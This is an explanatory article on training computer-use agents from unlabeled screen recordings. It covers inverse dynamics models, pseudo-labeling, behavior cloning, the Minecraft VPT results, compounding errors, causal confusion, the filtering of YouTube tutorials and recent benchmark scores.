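# Training computer-use agents on unlabeled screen recordings

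## What a screen recording contains and why agents are trained on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It receives an instruction and an image of the screen, chooses a click or keystroke, receives a new image, and repeats this until it finishes or gives up. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for one such model, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organizing a calendar among the jobs it can take over. Developers train these agents partly on demonstrations, but few demonstrations include a complete record of the person's input. Video of people using computers is plentiful because software tutorials, coding livestreams and game sessions have accumulated online for two decades. Almost all of these videos are unlabeled recordings, meaning they have no log of the mouse and keyboard input that produced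 them. Researchers therefore try to infer the missing input from the video and train agents on the result.

### Ten seconds of renaming a file

Suppose a short video shows someone renaming a file. The cursor moves to an icon called "notes" and the icon turns blue. A box opens around the name, the old text vanishes, the characters of "budget-2026" appear one after another, and the box closes. At 30 frames per second, ten seconds of this is 300 still images. Each image is a grid of colored pixels. The cursor is just some of those pixels, and the video file doesn't store its coordinates. If the person talked while working, the video also has a soundtrack, which may contain the only explanation of why they renamed the file.

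An input log would add a timed list of events: left button down at a given pixel at 2.140 seconds, the F2 key at 3.015, then B, U, D and so on, then Enter. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected demonstrations with such logs for *CUA-Suite*, on tasks as small as renaming a folder. They recorded video at 30 frames per second and logged every click, drag, scroll and keystroke to the millisecond.

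A log of keyboard and mouse input records actions that the video can leave unclear. On Windows, a person can start renaming a file by pressing F2 or by slowly clicking its name a second time, and can finish by pressing Enter or clicking empty space. If the whole new name appears between one frame and the next, the person probably pasted it, and a log would confirm whether they did. A key press that had no effect leaves no trace in the video.

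Some of the situation is in neither the video nor the log. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, write the state of a desktop at time $t$ as five parts:

$$s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is what the screen displays, such as the icons and their names. The hidden application state $h_t$ includes the contents of the clipboard and which window will receive the next keystroke. The persistent state $p_t$ includes the name actually stored on the disk, $r_t$ covers whether programs are running or have hung, and $c_t$ is the task context, including any corrections and safety limits. A screenshot renders the whole state, $o_t = R(s_t)$, but very different states can produce almost the same picture. For example, a saved and an unsaved document may differ by one character in the title bar. Keystrokes help to reconstruct some of the hidden state, since a logged copy command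 roughly indicates what is on the clipboard, but they help much less with $c_t$.

### From a recording to a trained agent

An action label records what the user did at a given moment, such as "press F2" or "left click at this position". Pillai and colleagues sort actions into five families (clicks, drags, scrolls, text entry and key commands), each with its own details, such as the start and end points of a drag. A trajectory is a sequence of screens and the actions taken between them, $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots)$. In the renaming example, the trajectory starts with the folder, then the click, then the folder with one file highlighted, and continues through F2, the typing and Enter. The dataset's designer decides whether typing "budget-2026" counts as one action or eleven key presses.

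A policy is the model that chooses the next action from what has been on the screen so far. It assigns a probability to each possible action, and behavior cloning trains it to predict the action that the recorded person took. In the usual form, training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$$

which is large when the policy gave a low probability to what the person really did. With the file highlighted, then, the policy should come to favor F2. The formula takes no account of whether some other action would have worked. Right-clicking and picking "Rename" from the menu does the same job, and it still counts as a miss. Where the data include a written instruction, the policy receives that as well, but a video from the internet seldom comes with one that matches what the person does at each point.

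Most current agents use a policy built on a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. The text specifies an action, and surrounding software carries it out. Developers train these models in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses a large, broad dataset, which might include screenshots and help pages about files. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller, cleaner dataset with a narrower focus, such as a few thousand logged trajectories of people renaming, moving and editing files. Developers can use screen video with inferred actions in either stage, but wrong labels do less harm in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

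### Why developers want unlabeled video

Agents are trained on unlabeled video because there is far more of it than labeled video. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, a post from Standard Intelligence, a small San Francisco company, reports that the company had 40,000 hours of screen recordings with labels from paid contractors and 11 million hours of screen video altogether, or 275 hours for every labeled hour. The post describes the usual recipe as fine-tuning a VLM on screenshots that contractors have annotated, then building practice environments in which the agent learns each kind of task by trial and reward. Each additional hour of annotation costs money, whereas the unlabeled video already exists.

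Public collections of logged demonstrations are far smaller. The one from Nayak and colleagues has about 55 hours covering roughly 10,000 tasks, or 20 seconds a task, twice the length of the renaming example. Both they and Standard Intelligence put the largest earlier open dataset at under 20 hours, but that figure comes from treating its 2 million screenshots as video at 30 frames per second. If each screenshot instead stands for one action, and an action takes two seconds, the same screenshots cover more than a thousand hours of work. Labeled data are scarce by either count, but "under 20 hours" overstates the shortage. A dataset like this does lack the movement between actions, such as the path of the cursor, a menu that opened briefly, or a half-finished drag.

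The actions in unlabeled video are often fairly easy to infer, and the video would be of little use if they weren't. Standard Intelligence gives the example of a "K" appearing in a text box, which very likely means the person pressed the K key. An inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the screens before and after it, can learn many such patterns.

### How well agents operate computers now

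The standard benchmark for computer-use agents began as *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks in real web and desktop applications that the research group XLANG Lab released in April 2024. For each task, a virtual machine starts in a prepared state, the agent receives an instruction and works for a limited number of steps, and a script then checks the result. If the task were renaming a file, the script could check that the folder contains the new name and no longer contains the old one. It wouldn't matter whether the agent used F2 or the menu.

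Such scripts proved hard to write. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of repairs by about ten people, who worked through more than 300 pieces of feedback. Websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors. Some scripts rejected correct work. In a task to double-space two paragraphs, for example, an agent could fail because of how it treated the blank line between them. The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, has the same tasks with better checks.

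Scores on it have risen fast. The best model in the original evaluation completed 12.24% of the tasks, compared with 72.36% for people. The leading system reached 60.76% in July 2025, and Pillai and colleagues note that the top agents had passed 85% by July 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on August 1, working by mouse and keyboard from the screen image. The highest entry, 90.2%, belongs to a system that could also act by writing code. The human figure dates from before the repairs, so it is imprecise to say that agents now outperform people, but scores on this test have little room left to rise.

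The cause of the rise is less clear. In 2025 XLANG Lab credited the leading models' success mainly to extensive human trajectory data, which would be a good reason to collect more. But the same post reports that Claude 4 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, scored 43.9%, ahead of the specialized UI-TARS at 40.0%, and suggests that better general training and reasoning help even when they aren't aimed at computer use. These comparisons are between finished systems, so they don't measure how much a given hour of demonstrations contributed.

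The tasks are also short, with a median of about two minutes for a person. The same group's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim in an old reimbursement portal. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank pages, and find an employee detail in an earlier report. A new email arrives partway through and changes the task. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by a program.

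Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Full completion counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In the original evaluation, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Newer models do considerably better. Steel.dev keeps a running table of results, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the highest partial score so far, on a revised version of the benchmark called OSWorld 2.1.

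| Agent | Version of the test and who ran it | Full completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Original evaluation, the benchmark's makers | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0, Snorkel AI (a co-author of the benchmark) | 31.4% | 68.3% | Steel.dev |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2.0, August release, Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.0, August release with modified tasks and grading, Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
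| GPT-6 Astra | 2.0, August release, tasks that need no internet, OpenAI | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.1, tasks that need no internet, Anthropic | not given | 89.3% | Anthropic |

The rows do not give a reliable ranking. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.4% of tasks in Snorkel's run, but the software company Vellum, restating Anthropic's own comparison, lists the same model at 39.6%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the offline part of version 2.0 and 79.5% on the offline part of 2.1, so some of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 probably comes from differences between the test versions. It is also impossible to calculate the full completion rate from a partial score. If an agent had an independent 89.3% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would finish only about 5% of tasks. Real agents' misses cluster in particular tasks, so the true share should be well above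 5%, but how far above is a guess. The best agents probably now finish between a third and two-fifths of these long tasks, and the newest models perhaps more.

### Operating software and knowing what to do with it

Footage might teach an agent both how to operate software and what people want done. The renaming video is good material for learning to operate software, because it shows the highlighted icon, the box that opens, and the effect of each step. It does not show why the person chose "budget-2026", whether a colleague's spreadsheet links to the old name, or whether the neighboring files should follow the same pattern. An agent could therefore reproduce every step correctly and still rename the wrong file later.

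Agents already operate software well on everyday office and web tasks, and more footage may not add much there. But in a preliminary evaluation by Nayak and colleagues, models failed about 60% of tasks in professional desktop applications, where users drag, rotate and adjust by eye. The case for continuous video looks strongest for these applications because it records the motion that a screenshot per click omits.

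*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures on long tasks to agents losing track of stated constraints, missing information that arrived midway, guessing when they should have asked, and skipping the final check, rather than to problems with clicking or coding. The agents spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. Stronger models have since been released, but the pattern matters for learning from video. A recording of a long job can show a person reopening an email or adding up a column twice, but it will rarely show the constraint that made them check.

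Recordings of such jobs are also hard to get. The benchmark's makers found that people seldom publish real professional workflows, which tend to involve sensitive data and in-house tools, and that public material leans toward introductory tutorials. To write tasks for unfamiliar software, their annotators watched YouTube tutorials, read the official documentation and tried the programs. For ideas about what someone might need to do, they also drew on Reddit discussions and their own work experience.

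## The basic method: infer the actions, then imitate them

The usual way to train an agent on unlabeled recordings has three stages. Researchers pay a small number of people to work with an input logger running, and train an inverse dynamics model (IDM) on those recordings. They then run the IDM over a much larger collection of unlabeled video to infer action labels, called pseudo-labels. Finally, they train a policy on the pseudo-labeled video by behavior cloning. OpenAI first applied the method at scale in 2022, to the video game Minecraft, and Standard Intelligence follows the same stages with desktop recordings.

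Minecraft players start with nothing in a randomly generated world made of blocks. They chop trees for logs, turn logs into planks and tools, and dig for stone, iron and eventually diamonds. To make an item, they open a menu and drag materials into a grid with the mouse, so part of the game resembles ordinary software.

### The forerunner: an IDM trained on random actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, had already combined an IDM with behavior cloning, without logging anyone's input. Their agent took random actions in a simulated environment while software stored the state before and after each one. They trained an IDM on these records, $P(a \mid s_i, s_{i+1})$, which gives the probability that the agent took action $a$ between states $s_i$ and $s_{i+1}$. They then used the IDM to label each step of demonstrations that contained only states with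 the most likely action, and trained a policy on the labeled demonstrations by behavior cloning. An extended version repeats a cycle in which the new policy acts in the environment, its experience improves the IDM, and the improved IDM relabels the demonstrations.

This method is limited by exploration, because the IDM learns only about actions and effects that the agent has encountered. Collecting one log in Minecraft takes 60 consecutive frames of attacking the tree. An agent that chooses at random whether to attack, with even odds in each frame, has a one in $2^{60}$ chance of doing this, or roughly one in a billion billion. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) therefore used paid players instead of a random agent. People reach most of the relevant parts of the game in ordinary play, so the team could train the IDM once and leave it fixed.

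### Why labeling takes less data than acting

The IDM and the policy both output a probability for each possible action at time $t$, but they receive different parts of the video:

$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$, and $T$ is the time of the last frame in the clip. The IDM can use frames from after the action, but the policy can't, because those frames don't exist yet when a running agent has to choose its action.

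Suppose a player has just chopped a few logs, and in the next frame the inventory menu is open. The E key opens that menu, so the IDM can read the action off the screen. The policy has to predict it from the frames before, when the player might equally have gone on chopping or turned toward a sheep. Which one happens depends on the player's plan, and even an ideal policy could only spread its probability over the options. In terms of information theory, the average uncertainty about $a_t$ given the whole clip can't exceed the uncertainty given only its beginning:

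$$H(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \le H(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The IDM also has a simpler rule to learn. The E key opens the inventory for every player in every world, but people open it for many different reasons. Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same logged recordings and found the IDM about a hundred times more data-efficient.

The policy then trains with the same behavior-cloning loss used for logged data, except that each action $a_t$ comes from the IDM.

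The IDM processed 128 frames at a time, or 6.4 seconds of play at 20 frames per second. Near the end of each clip, it had few later frames from which to infer the action, so the team moved the window forward 64 frames at a time and kept only the labels from its middle half.

### What the Minecraft agent learned from video

Baker and colleagues hired players at $20 an hour to use a version of the game that logged their input. They trained the IDM on 1,962 hours of the logged play. On logged play held back for testing, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movement. But the test recordings came from the same modified game as the training data. Web video had no input logs to check against, so the IDM's accuracy there is unknown.

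There is indirect evidence that the labels were good enough. The team trained several IDMs on different amounts of logged play, used each to label the same videos, and cloned a policy from each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the IDM was trained on at least 10 hours of logged play. They improved quickly up to 100 hours, which cost about $2,000, and hardly at all beyond that.

Keyword searches turned up about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. Filtering out other game modes and footage with overlays left about 70,000. The team trained a policy with half a billion parameters on these hours, using 720 GPUs for nine days. Without further training, the policy could chop trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, the workbench that most later items require. It also swam, hunted animals and ate what it found. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play,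 compared with 5.44 for the paid players. It also couldn't be told to make one, because it had learned to continue the video and had no input for a goal.

In a comparison of mostly smaller models, only those trained on more than 5,000 hours of video made crafting tables. Logging 70,000 hours of play would have cost $1.4 million in wages alone.

### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added

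The team next fine-tuned the policy on narrower data. After training on about 3,000 hours of pseudo-labeled video from the start of new games, the agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables but learned no new skills. Training on about 420 hours of logged play, in which people had ten minutes to build a simple house, increased crafting tables 213-fold, and the agent began to make wooden and then stone tools. That is about 40 tables an hour, several times what the paid players made, and a player rarely needs more than a few. The fine-tuned agent had probably learned what people do in the first minutes of building a house and kept doing it.

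For harder goals the team used reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays, receives rewards for results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. The agent had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. It earned a reward for each item along the way, such as logs, a furnace or iron.

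Reinforcement learning made almost no progress from random behavior. An agent that started from the video-trained policy learned everything up to mining iron ore and building furnaces. One that started from the version fine-tuned on early-game video obtained an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People with the same goal obtained them in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively. A penalty for drifting away from the original policy was essential, because without it the agent forgot how to do the later steps while it was still practicing the early ones.

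The project's best-known result, the diamond pickaxe, required reinforcement learning as well as video. The reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 233,000 hours of play, more than three times the length of the filtered video. Training on video first let the agent reach rewards often enough to learn from them.

Later work casts some doubt on whether logged play is best used to train an IDM. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) cloned the paid players' recordings directly, without the web video. Their policy, which had a newer design and trained on the stretches relevant to the goal, beat the VPT agent fine-tuned without reinforcement learning. They changed several things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the pseudo-labels. They also say their full system, Dreamer 4, used 100 times less data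 than VPT, but that figure counts VPT's 270,000 hours of video before filtering. The ratio is about 28 if we count only the 70,000 hours VPT trained on.

Dreamer 4 suggests another use for unlabeled video. It learns to predict the next frames from past frames and actions, whereas an IDM infers the actions from the frames. It then trains its policy in these predicted frames. The policy obtained diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes without interacting with the real game during training. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of 2,541 hours of video, and the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as a model given all the actions.

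Other groups have applied the original method to many games. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) combined gameplay with logged actions and public video labeled by an IDM to train an agent that could play simple Roblox and MS-DOS games. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a model to imitate the play in 40,000 hours of public video covering more than 1,000 games, using automatically extracted actions. On games outside its training data, the model achieved success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than models trained from scratch.

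### Small errors compound

All of these systems inherit the weaknesses of behavior cloning. The oldest known one is that the policy trains on situations the demonstrator got into but must act in situations it gets into itself. Suppose it errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step as long as everything looks familiar. If errors had no consequences, a task of $T$ steps would contain about $T\epsilon$ of them. But one mistake can lead to a screen that appears in no recording, and in the worst case the policy then errs at every remaining step. The first error falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon$ and spoils up to $T - t + 1$ steps, so the expected number of errors is at most

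$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, this comes to about 5 errors, compared with 0.1 if errors did not lead to further errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$, where $J$ is the total cost of a task and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator. They propose DAgger, which runs the learned policy, asks the demonstrator what to do in each situation the policy reached, and retrains on the answers. Errors then grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the demonstrator could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without such a condition, no algorithm can avoid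 quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the demonstrator. Such queries are impossible with internet video, because the demonstrators are not available.

How much this matters on a desktop therefore depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Ctrl+Z can undo a mistyped file name but not a sent email. In physical control, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that a policy can limit compounding errors by predicting a short sequence of actions and executing several before its next observation. The proof assumes that disturbances die out by themselves, but a wrong number in a spreadsheet stays there.

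Tests of computer-use agents show the effect. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to finish tasks in which a real agent had already made a mistake. OpenCUA-32B, an open model, succeeded in 45.5% of cases when it took over right after the mistake and in 25.9% when it took over five steps later. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied longer tasks, in which a mistake took a median of 17 steps to become visible. In one, a user asked for his usual salad order. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the error became visible only at step 43, when it reported the task done. Many of the agents tested had training besides imitation, so the results don't measure how much of the problem comes from cloning.

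More demonstrations of flawless work may not help much, because they never show how to recover from mistakes. Hu and colleagues classify VideoAgentTrek, a large dataset that an IDM labeled from screen video, as containing only perfect runs. They fine-tuned an open model on 8,600 examples in which an agent makes a mistake that is then successfully repaired. On tasks begun from a clean start, the model's success rate within three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. This suggests that recordings in which someone makes a mistake and fixes it are worth keeping.

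### The policy copies habits and mistakes

Behavior cloning gives a demonstrator's uncorrected mistakes the same weight as good actions. The bound from Ross and colleagues limits only how much worse the model performs than the demonstrator, so it doesn't cover the demonstrator's own mistakes.

Players' harmless habits can also make a policy trained on their recordings less reliable. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on more than 8,300 hours of logged play from many games. In one level, the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Many of the recorded players pressed them in passing while turning around, so the footage gave little sign that the presses mattered. The policy pressed all three buttons in about 20% of trials, and in about 80% when it was given a written instruction to press the red buttons.

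### The policy can rely on the wrong cue

A policy may also predict actions from something that accompanies them without causing them. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. A policy that relies on the light will predict the recorded actions well, but on the road it will fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until someone brakes.

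A policy that predicts recorded actions more accurately can still perform worse when it acts. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" describes a test in the video game Pong with the previous action printed on the screen. The policy that could see it predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but played worse. The paper also cites a driving experiment in which a policy with access to the car's past positions predicted better than one without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. Accuracy on held-out recordings won't reveal this problem, so the policy also has to be tested by letting it act.

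*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the most common form as the agent copying its own previous action. VPT may have had this problem. People do nothing in 35% of Minecraft frames, but early versions of the agent often did nothing in 95% or more. Baker and colleagues reduced the inactivity by removing idle frames from the training data.

Some tutorials display each key as the presenter presses it. A policy trained on these recordings could learn to press F2 when "F2" appears in the corner of the screen, but that caption will never appear when the agent is working alone. For an inverse dynamics model (IDM), the same caption is a nearly perfect label. In general, an IDM needs the visible effects of an action to infer what the action was, but a policy that relies on them to choose its actions is likely to fail.

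Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 1.2 billion parameters and found that, by their own measure, larger models trained on more data relied less on misleading cues. They even give the policy its earlier actions as input, because without them it acts continuously where a person would pause.

### Why Minecraft was easier than a desktop

Baker and colleagues already mention computer use as a possible application, with using Photoshop and booking flights as examples. But their IDM had to learn only one program, with one set of rules and mostly the same look. On a desktop, the same key press does different things in a spreadsheet and a drawing program, and new programs keep appearing.

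The controls were limited as well. The agent had 20 buttons plus mouse movement, which the team divided into 11 steps in each direction. It couldn't type freely. That mattered little in the full game, where typing is useful mainly for searching a recipe book that the agent could browse with the mouse, but it would have made renaming a file to "budget-2026" impossible.

The team also shrank each frame to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which the game's menus remained legible. An ordinary 1920 by 1080 screen has about 127 times as many pixels, and much of the important information on it is small text.

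Finally, a few seconds of video usually contained the evidence for an action. Chopping a tree takes three seconds and the result is visible at once. But on a desktop, someone may copy a paragraph, answer two emails and paste the paragraph ten minutes later. The copy command changes nothing on the screen, so an IDM with a six-second window would have to label it from footage that doesn't include the paste.

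## Choosing and filtering the recordings

A desktop IDM has to work across hundreds of programs, so the choice of recordings matters more than it did in Minecraft. Gaps in the small logged collection that trains the IDM lead to wrong labels. The IDM then labels a large collection, mostly from YouTube, and the agent has nothing to imitate where that collection has gaps.

### Recordings with logged input

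Screen recorders made for streaming don't log keys and clicks, so research groups often build their own. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes one that captures the screen at 60 frames per second along with sound, key presses, mouse events and the state of the windows, all on a shared clock. With it, 14 people recorded 335.6 hours of play in 31 games within a month, about 24 hours each on average. The recorder also works for office software, but the team chose games because play is varied and reveals little private information.

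*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu et al., 2025) used 154 hours of desktop work with input logs from OpenCUA, an open project for building computer-use agents. The logs contain about 772,000 events, or one every 0.7 seconds. More than half are clicks. Only 2,570 are keyboard shortcuts and 57 are middle-button clicks, so an IDM trained on these logs has few examples of either to learn from.

The 55 hours of recordings from Nayak and colleagues cover 87 applications, an average of 38 minutes each. The team asked experts to devise tasks they would do in a real job. The team used only open-source programs with permissive licenses so it could release the recordings freely. The recordings therefore show LibreOffice instead of Microsoft Office, which has similar functions but arranges its menus differently.

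The research group p(doom) gathers recordings from people's everyday work. Its recorder, described in *crowd-cast*, runs on the contributor's computer and filters what it captures by which application is in front. The group trained an IDM on recordings from Macs. According to its documentation, *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, the model can confuse Cmd with Ctrl. This is to be expected, since Cmd+C on a Mac and Ctrl+C on Windows both copy, and its training data contains mostly the first. The group also posted 44 five-second test clips on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. Unlike Choi and colleagues, it deliberately left out games, because it wants to measure performance on office work.

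Standard Intelligence has by far the largest logged collection, at 40,000 hours, or 260 times what Lu and colleagues used. Employees recorded some of it alongside the contractors, according to TBPN Digest's *Standard Intelligence trains computer-use models on 30fps screen capture* (2026). At the $20 an hour OpenAI paid its Minecraft players, logging 40,000 hours would cost $800,000 in wages, and logging 11 million hours would cost $220 million.

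Public collections of recordings with logged input are growing. Hugging Face's *Cursor Streams* has 156 hours of recordings with timed mouse events, in stretches averaging 48 seconds, across 105 applications. Hugging Face's *cad 1000 hours* has 1,022 hours of people using design and engineering software, with mouse and keyboard logged. Its 597 jobs average 1.7 hours each, and every recording comes with the task specification, the source materials and the finished work. Few other recordings include a statement of what the person was supposed to produce.

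### Why "unlabeled" video still depends on labels

The video is unlabeled when developers find it. By the time an agent trains on it, every action has a label, usually derived from someone's logged input. Dividing the hours of video by the hours of logs shows how much video each project labels per hour of logged input.

| Project | Logged hours behind the IDM | Hours of video to label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
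| Choi and colleagues | 267 | over 1,000 | about 4 to 1 |
| Baker and colleagues (Minecraft) | 1,962 | 70,000 | 36 to 1 |
| Lu and colleagues | 154 | up to 7,377 | up to 48 to 1 |
| Standard Intelligence | 40,000 | 11 million | 275 to 1 |

The figure of 267 hours, from 29 games, comes from the IDM's documentation (Hugging Face's *Generalist-IDM-1B*) and is lower than the 335.6 hours collected. The ratio of 275 to 1 is based on all 11 million hours Standard Intelligence has, but the company trained its agent on only a portion of them, so the ratio in use was lower.

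A high ratio is not a problem in itself, since one rule about what a key press looks like can apply to any amount of video. The danger is that the IDM makes systematic errors. If it occasionally mistakes one letter for another at random, the policy will mostly learn the right letter from the other examples. But if the logs came only from Macs and the IDM labels a Windows user's Ctrl as Cmd, the mistake will recur throughout the Windows video, and adding more video won't correct it.

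Lu and colleagues say that their method eliminates manual annotation, which is true of the YouTube videos, but people still had to produce the 154 hours of logs by using computers. Xiong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video2GUI*, use no logged recordings to label the actions. They give the video to Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, and ask it what the person did, though Google may have used human labels to train Gemini. The team puts the cost of labeling at about 7.6 cents per sample, and the resulting dataset has 12.7 million trajectories. If each trajectory counts as one sample, the total is nearly $1 million, more than the estimated wages for 40,000 hours of logging.

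### Starting from good channels

Lu and colleagues began with YouTube searches such as "Excel tutorial" and "How to use Windows" and checked the first results by hand. They assumed that a channel mostly has one kind of video. If at least 80% of a sample from a channel met their standards, they took the whole channel without looking at the rest, and used its tags to find more. This produced about 55,600 videos, or 10,000 hours.

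The standards required a direct screen recording, not one filmed with a camera, in horizontal format and without frequent zooming. A presenter's face or a title could cover at most a tenth of the screen. The video also had to be in English, have captions and be no more than five years old.

Even a good tutorial has stretches in which nobody operates anything, such as a slide explaining what a pivot table is. To remove these, the team trained a small image model to detect the mouse cursor. They made its 15,000 training images by pasting pictures of Windows and Mac cursors onto screenshots, so they knew each cursor's position without having to label it by hand. On test images the detector found about 89% of the cursors, and about 91% of its detections were correct. The team ran it on one or two frames per second and kept stretches of at least six seconds in which 80% of the frames contained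 a cursor. That left 7,377 of the 10,000 hours. One GPU can scan about 840 hours of video in a day, so it would finish the whole collection in 12 days.

A visible cursor is only a rough sign that someone is using the software. A lecturer can move the cursor over a slide, and some systems hide it while the user types. In the ten-second video of someone renaming a file, sampled at two frames per second, suppose the cursor disappears for the two seconds in which the person types "budget-2026". It is then visible in 16 of the 20 frames, or 80%, and the clip just passes. If a programmer types for a full minute, the filter could discard that minute, so it may remove some of the keyboard work that the collection most needs.

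The channel method also limits variety. The videos came from somewhat more than 50 channels, which contributed an average of at most about 1,100 videos and 200 hours each. Videos from the same channel are likely to share one presenter's screen layout and favorite menus. About 36% of the videos deal with the operating system itself and only 16% with office software.

### Starting from 500 million descriptions

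Xiong and colleagues started with the titles, descriptions and keywords of 500 million YouTube videos. The videos would have filled hundreds of petabytes, too much to download, so the first filter relied only on the text. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to classify 10,000 of the descriptions, and about 400, or 4%, seemed to belong to videos of someone operating software. The instructions excluded slide presentations, hardware reviews, and gaming, except for tutorials on a game's menus or settings. The team then trained a smaller, faster model on these classifications and ran it over the full list. This left about 20 million videos, again 4%.

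The second filter examined the first minute of each remaining video, including the sound. Gemini scored about 200 hours of sample video on three scales from 1 to 5: relevance to operating software, clarity of instruction, and recording quality. A smaller model learned to reproduce the scores. The filter kept the 4.16 million videos that scored at least 4.2 on all three scales, or one in 120 of the original entries. The team labeled only those shorter than 12 minutes, about 300,000 hours in total.

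Five graduate students who had worked on similar agents then rated samples from each stage on a five-point scale. The average rose from 1.22 for the unfiltered videos to 2.12 after the text filter and 4.45 after the video filter. The students judged relevance and recording quality, much as the video filter had, so their ratings mainly confirm that it selects what its designers asked for. They can't show that an agent learns more from these videos than from others. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report training an agent on the rejected footage for comparison.

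### What tutorials leave out

Both procedures favor instructional videos. Lu and colleagues had a language model sort their 55,600 videos by title and description, and it labeled 69.6% as tutorials. Most of the rest gave background information, such as product overviews, and made little use of the desktop.

Xiong and colleagues give a video 5 for relevance if it explains what the buttons and menus do rather than completing a whole project. A video that splits its time between explaining features and completing a simple project gets at most 4, which is below the cutoff. A video without narration or subtitles gets 1 for clarity. Suppose an accountant records three hours of closing a company's books without narration. This might be the best available demonstration of the job, but it would be excluded for the missing narration alone, for finishing a project instead of explaining features, or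 for being 15 times the maximum length.

Captions of speech help later in the process, when a language model writes a reason for each step. But requiring them selects recordings of people who talk while they work, and most people at a computer don't. Lu and colleagues' rule also removes every video that isn't in English, whereas Xiong and colleagues collected videos in many languages.

Tutorial makers can also rehearse, and they can cut moments when they hunted for a menu or opened the wrong file. That would explain why Hu and colleagues found only perfect runs in VideoAgentTrek, although the labeling may also have removed some mistakes.

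Age is harder to deal with. Much of the older footage shows buttons that have since moved or disappeared, and an agent that learned their positions would click in the wrong place. Discarding everything more than five years old avoids this. But offices keep some systems running long after people stop making videos about them, so the limit also makes it harder to train agents to use old software, like the reimbursement portal in *OSWorld 2.0*.

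Filtering can't remove the bias that comes from a tutorial maker having a different goal from someone doing the job. A presenter explaining how to rename a file might press F2 and type a name, then rename the same file by clicking it slowly, then do it again from the right-click menu. This helps a viewer compare the three methods, but behavior cloning imitates the whole sequence, so a policy trained on many such videos could learn to rename a file again after renaming it. Presenters also tend to choose the method that is easiest to follow on screen, even when an experienced user would press a shortcut. They often work with invented data, so they have no reason to check a row before deleting it.

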